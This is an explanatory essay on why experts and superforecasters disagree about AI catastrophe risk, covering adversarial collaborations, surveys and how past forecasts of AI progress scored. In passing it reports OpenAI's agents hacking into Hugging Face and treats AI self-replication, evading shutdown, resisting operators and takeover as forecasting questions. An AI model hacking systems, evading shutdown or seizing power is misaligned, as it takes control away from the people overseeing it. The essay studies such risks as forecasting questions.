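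The process also takes a lot of work, and experts were more eager to suggest questions than to judge them. Language models might reduce the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest at a 2023 forecasting event, where people rated possible cruxes without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from the other participants. The public can forecast four of the Institute's own questions, and the extinction risk given each answer, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

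### If AI research sped up

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a pilot study with the Institute on the automation of AI research. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, defined as some two-year period before 2029 bringing as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

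Effective compute measures computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large.

The median expert gave the threefold speed-up a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Participants then supposed that by 2027 AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so the gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Participants would have learned little from success on a test of day-long tasks, because many already expected it.

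METR's conclusion that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration holds only if AI succeeds at them. A superforecaster who says 8 percent now and would say 18 percent after a success must say less than 8 percent after a failure. An expert whose estimate would hardly rise after a success has little reason to lower it much after a failure, unless they were almost certain that AI would succeed. A failure would therefore probably widen the gap a little.

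A third condition, that a panel of experts agrees AI could replace human researchers, would probably have divided the groups further. The experts in the study thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if this condition were met, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each event more than an 18 percent chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. When they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar ratios, which didn't close the gap. If both groups doubled their estimates, for example, 18 and 0.5 percent would become 36 and 1 percent, and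 the gap would double.

The written explanations suggest why. Experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up meant AGI had arrived and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided about the first assumption and doubted the second, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way. The medians are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also acknowledges that its experts aren't representative of AI specialists in general.

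Measuring acceleration is itself difficult. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capabilities. But none of the four is effective compute, so people could accept this finding and still disagree about whether the pilot's threshold was near.

### What the scores can miss

People often give conditional estimates that can't all be true. Suppose someone sees a 1 percent chance that a colleague will leave work on time, a 10 percent chance that the colleague's last meeting will end by 5:30, and a 50 percent chance of leaving on time if it does. The last two figures imply at least a 5 percent chance of leaving on time. In general, P(*c*) × P(*U*|*c*) can't be more than P(*U*), though estimates that meet this condition can still be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to correct inconsistent answers and in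 the end dropped 13 of 647 sets, some because they implied that a catastrophe was impossible or certain.

*The promise of conditional forecasting* uses inconsistencies in a person's forecasts to identify questions that matter to them. In its example, someone who starts at 10 percent thinks about a related event and finds that their conditional estimates imply 13 percent. Thinking about the event changed their mind, which suggests that it matters to them.

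Distant outcomes are another problem, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to learn from it. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends "reciprocal scoring", which rewards top forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. This gives them a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can settle yet, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

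It is easier to test whether people change their minds as they said they would. In 2023, participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic of AI risk gave this a 20 percent chance, but the question's median value of information among sceptics was zero, meaning the typical sceptic did not expect the answer to change their view. AI has since solved one of the listed problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). If the sceptics predicted their own reactions correctly, most of them should be no more worried. McCaslin and colleagues have suggested surveying their participants again from 2030 onwards, as their questions are settled.

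Other answers may be open to dispute. The question about power-seeking AI lists hacking as an example, and OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. But the answer is yes only if the developer also tries to disable or destroy the system, and people could disagree about whether pausing parts of its development, as OpenAI did, is enough.

Some disagreements are about concepts or values rather than events. *The promise of conditional forecasting* points out that people think with different basic concepts. One person may expect competent institutions to handle every crisis well, and so treat the outcome of one crisis as evidence about the next, while another may judge each crisis separately. The essay suggests that they put their own probabilities on each other's trees, which could show whether they disagree about the events or about how the events are connected. This won't help people who disagree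 about values, such as whether a peaceful handover of power to AI would be a catastrophe.

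## Do experts converge when they examine their disagreements together?

The evidence so far suggests that experts mostly do not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked worried specialists and sceptical forecasters to argue about AI risk for weeks or months. Both times, the gap between their estimates stayed large.

### The 2022 tournament

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast several threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on such threats. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI and extinction, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round.)

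The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In later stages, the two groups worked together. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts, and they also gave participants an incentive to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

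Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The median forecasts for extinction from AI, mentioned earlier, ended at 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

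Critics blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too many other questions to deal with. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that team discussion declined over the months.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up that tried to address these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to work out why and what evidence would settle the matter.

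The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and expected them to put the risk above 10 percent.

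The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside experts. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and met one-to-one by video every two weeks. On these calls, each person summarised the other's views and the pair looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

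The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than most surveys do, as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
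| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 25 to 20 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent, said this was at least partly because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

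Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. There was also no comparison group that forecast twice without talking to the other side. The five-point change is therefore probably larger than the effect of the discussion.

### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. These six were among the most informative to one group or the other. The figures are group medians and can be compared with the groups' starting estimates of 25 and 0.1 percent.

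| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
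| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

The first question did most to narrow the gap. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9 percent (both aliases), were a typical pair. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent. The second case is more likely, so the pair could expect to end up about 1 point closer, roughly 5 percent of their disagreement.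 Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates if nothing alarming happens.

Each group would have learned most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. For the concerned group, these were the five alignment researchers, who included Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda. The median sceptic would have ignored them, so the question of whether they would change their minds was also the one most likely to push the groups apart. Christiano's figures from late 2026 don't suggest that his estimate has halved.

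Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. People who use growth forecasts to argue about AI risk may be arguing about something that neither side finds relevant.

No single question explained much of the gap, which isn't surprising. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. If two people agreed that some likely event would settle the matter, their estimates would probably be closer already.

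The answers were also unstable, so the ranking of cruxes is only a rough guide. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two AI accidents with rising death tolls, their median estimate of the risk if the accidents happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17 percent, lower than their starting estimate. Some presumably thought that such accidents would frighten governments into acting.

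### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on some other outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The organisers also asked about bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

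| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of disaster at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that period.

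The similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000 and the groups may have been thinking of different disasters. For the period before 2100, the concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately wiping out humanity at 12 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.02 percent. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4 percent against 2, to people misusing AI in a way that makes life miserable.

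The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. In follow-up interviews, sceptics said AI might do nearly all mental work while people still had to handle many uncommon but important tasks, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. They expected robots to lag behind, and gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

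A milder definition of disaster didn't always narrow the gap between the groups. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 32 percent and sceptics 1 percent. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, one reader objected that the main definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover, since an AI could seize power while the economy boomed and most people survived. The organisers replied that they had wanted to include such outcomes but had struggled to define them precisely enough.

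Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity, because both were "too damn high". On that view, the groups could want the same policy even though they disagreed about the probability.

### An evening at Harvard

People new to the subject change their views more easily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

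About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The effect depended on how much they already knew about the arguments:

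| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and the results leave out half of the people in the room. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also an author of the paper. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

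The event didn't bring people's views together either. The hour of persuasion created a disagreement between newcomers and more experienced participants. Familiarity with the subject had no clear connection with people's estimates beforehand, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher ones.

### What opponents have signed together

Some opponents have publicly looked for common ground. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In July, members of both writing teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

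They set out the result in a joint statement that November. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement carried by the magazine Asterisk, agreed on 11 points:

- Until "strong AGI" exists, AI is a normal technology.
- Strong AGI that arrived within the next decade would not be normal.
- AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
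- AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Alignment is unsolved.
- Today's AI systems should not control critical systems.
- Developers should be open about safety, and independent auditors should check their systems.
- Governments need the expertise to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
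- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can therefore do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

The statement is a useful record of what the two sides already shared, but it doesn't show that either side persuaded the other. Three "AI 2027" authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI since April, from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2033 and 2035, but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Some of the shared claims are also weak enough for people with very different expectations to accept, such as the claim that it was "possible" that AI would match experts on a list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Views that opponents share can also be mistaken. The signatories all expected that AI would still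 be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

The main dispute is about what happens once AI automates AI research. The "AI 2027" team expected a rapid jump in ability. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles would hold it back, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The "AI 2027" side called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But Kapoor and Narayanan have written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Whether it does is therefore a crux, and evidence on it may come fairly soon.

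### Why the gap stayed open

Lack of time doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it, and the organisers judged that each side could summarise the other's case well. At Harvard, three-quarters of those who already knew a great deal about the subject kept their answer, which suggests that most persuasion happens when people first hear the arguments.

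The two sides still did not fully understand each other. A reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the opposing case left out the concerned participants' first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

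The arguments for high risk may be weak. One commenter on the summary argued that people who make a long, complicated argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. A participant in the study replied that those records came from geopolitical questions settled within months. The organisers had also picked these superforecasters because they gave low estimates, so their resistance is weak evidence of how a random group would react. The sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on near-term questions, so neither side could point to a clearly better record.

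Different starting points explain more. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann shows that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they have the same priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. People with different priors can respond to evidence in exactly the same way and never agree. Suppose both groups saw evidence that they agreed should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. The concerned group's median would rise from 20 to 71 percent and the sceptical group's from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, more than tripling the gap between them.

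The participants' reasoning fits this account. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. One participant called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Default-success reasoning treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires a chain of events, as Carlsmith's premises do, while default-failure reasoning treats survival that way, as Soares did in criticising Carlsmith.

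This also affects which side bears the burden of proof. A commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics could point to the historical record. Another commenter accepted this explanation but didn't think it justified the reliance, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Sceptics in the study made a similar argument, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated before they worried more.

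Attributing the difference to priors doesn't show that both priors are reasonable, and attachment to a position could produce the same pattern. Each group would follow its own peers if those peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would do this less out of loyalty than because they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, but they didn't test this.

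Researchers in other fields also seem reluctant to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about joint studies with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many in the last group felt they had learned when each side's theory holds.

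Some concerned participants in the AI study were more willing to change their risk estimates than their forecasts implied. Most of the concerned group had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Then governments began to pay attention to AI, and three members of the group lowered their estimates within eight weeks.

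## Which groups' forecasts have been accurate so far?

AI experts have so far forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters have. If the two groups can't persuade each other, an outsider could decide to trust the experts because of this record. But their lead comes from a few years of unusually fast progress, and someone who is right about the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about whether people can control AI.

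### The 2022 tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the organisers can now score some of the tournament's forecasts, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

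Superforecasters and experts differed more on AI. This table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what later happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
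| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

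The experts in both AI and climate expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Knowledge of the field may partly explain the experts' better results on AI, but a general tendency to expect progress would have produced the same pattern.

The typical participant also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Questions that favor forecasters who expect nothing unusual are a poor test of whether they could foresee an unprecedented disaster.

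The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There may be no link, or 38 questions may measure skill too roughly to show one. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2 (0.4 × √0.25). Either way, the scores are no reason to prefer either the worried participants' view of the long run or the sceptics'.

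More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who expect fast progress did better in a survey of forecasts about 2025. The newsletter AI Digest collected the forecasts from 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

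| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
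| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were good at predicting benchmark scores and worse at predicting effects on the world. Even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did.

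Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Some people expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, so they can still forecast rapid gains on every benchmark.

The LEAP panel expected such gains to come later. In late 2025, its median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they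 had solved three different ones. AI's abilities had therefore improved less than the top score had.

The same thing happened in spring 2026. LEAP's members forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person takes. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

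The broadest comparison is the writer Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd also judged that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

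Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported. Todd had given something like this only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94 percent by September.

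Todd offers two explanations for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not realized that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Todd scored forecasts in October, which made underestimates easier to find, because a year-end forecast can be shown to be too low before the year is over but not too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and had made some of them. The finding that most people underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve is still convincing, because the misses were so large. But most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

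The scenario "AI 2027" was wrong in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as it described. Software benchmarks were behind schedule, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. They reached 65 percent by first averaging results within categories such as revenue, and giving every prediction equal weight would have produced 75 percent. By August 2026, they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

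Forecasters can also be wrong about how much they know. Carlini (2025) asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the right answer. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that at most half could be right.

### A group that shortened its own forecasts

The AI Futures Project researchers who wrote "AI 2027" regularly update their forecasts. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. One milestone they track is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to faster growth in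 the length of tasks that AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, while colleagues still gave January 2029 and January 2030.

A much larger change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

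All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

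Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also took the thousands of possible futures that their model generates and kept only those that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. But this method relies on the few futures in which the model happened to be right, and they admit that they don't know why it was wrong in the others.

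Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, also found METR's report alarming. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions people drew from them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One reason is that Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports, some of which said that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest AI, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing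 power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied only AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that AI may soon automate that research. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back afterwards, and METR's report is no evidence against this view.

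Measurements from inside two AI companies also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. People can therefore agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about how close AI is to replacing researchers.

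A forecaster who reacts correctly to evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts three times in a row in 2026, which might mean it was reacting too slowly each time. But if each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### How many tests there have been

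Dozens of forecasting questions have been scored, but many of them test the same thing. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as a single test, they favour the experts' view of AI by only about 3 to 1. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios would give 65 to 1.

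Statisticians have a formula for such cases. If the errors on *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they reveal as much about a group's average error as this number of independent questions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more questions at that correlation can't raise the figure above 2. The true correlation is unknown, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its review tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of ability.

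If AI progress had stalled in 2025, superforecasters would have looked more accurate than AI experts on the same questions. The ranking may also already be out of date. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than LEAP's experts did.

### From speed to danger

Even perfectly accurate forecasts of AI progress would settle only part of the argument about risk. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six premises gave the first, that powerful AI systems would be possible by 2070, an 80 percent chance. Raising that figure to 100 percent would increase the product of their answers only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent, because their low estimate comes mostly from the later premises, about whether AI would do great harm and whether people could stop it.

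The speed of AI progress can also affect those later premises. LEAP's median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who shares that view and has underestimated the pace of AI should now be more worried. How much more depends on how well they think people would cope, which none of the scored questions tests.

In the survey for 2025, the closest question to such a test was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' autonomy. Forecasters gave this a 65 percent chance, and it happened. But the rating measured what the models could do, and a model able to resist its operators might never try, or might fail.

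Forecasts of catastrophe are almost impossible to score while things go well. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 25 percent, spread evenly over the remaining years, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The first person would put the chance of ten safe years at about 97 percent and the second at almost 100 percent, so ten safe years would favour the second person's forecast by only 1.03 to 1. Shorter forecasts are slightly easier to test. In September, Paul Christiano estimated a 15 percent chance of losing control of AI within three years. If that doesn't happen, the outcome will favour a near-zero estimate over his by about 1.2 to 1.
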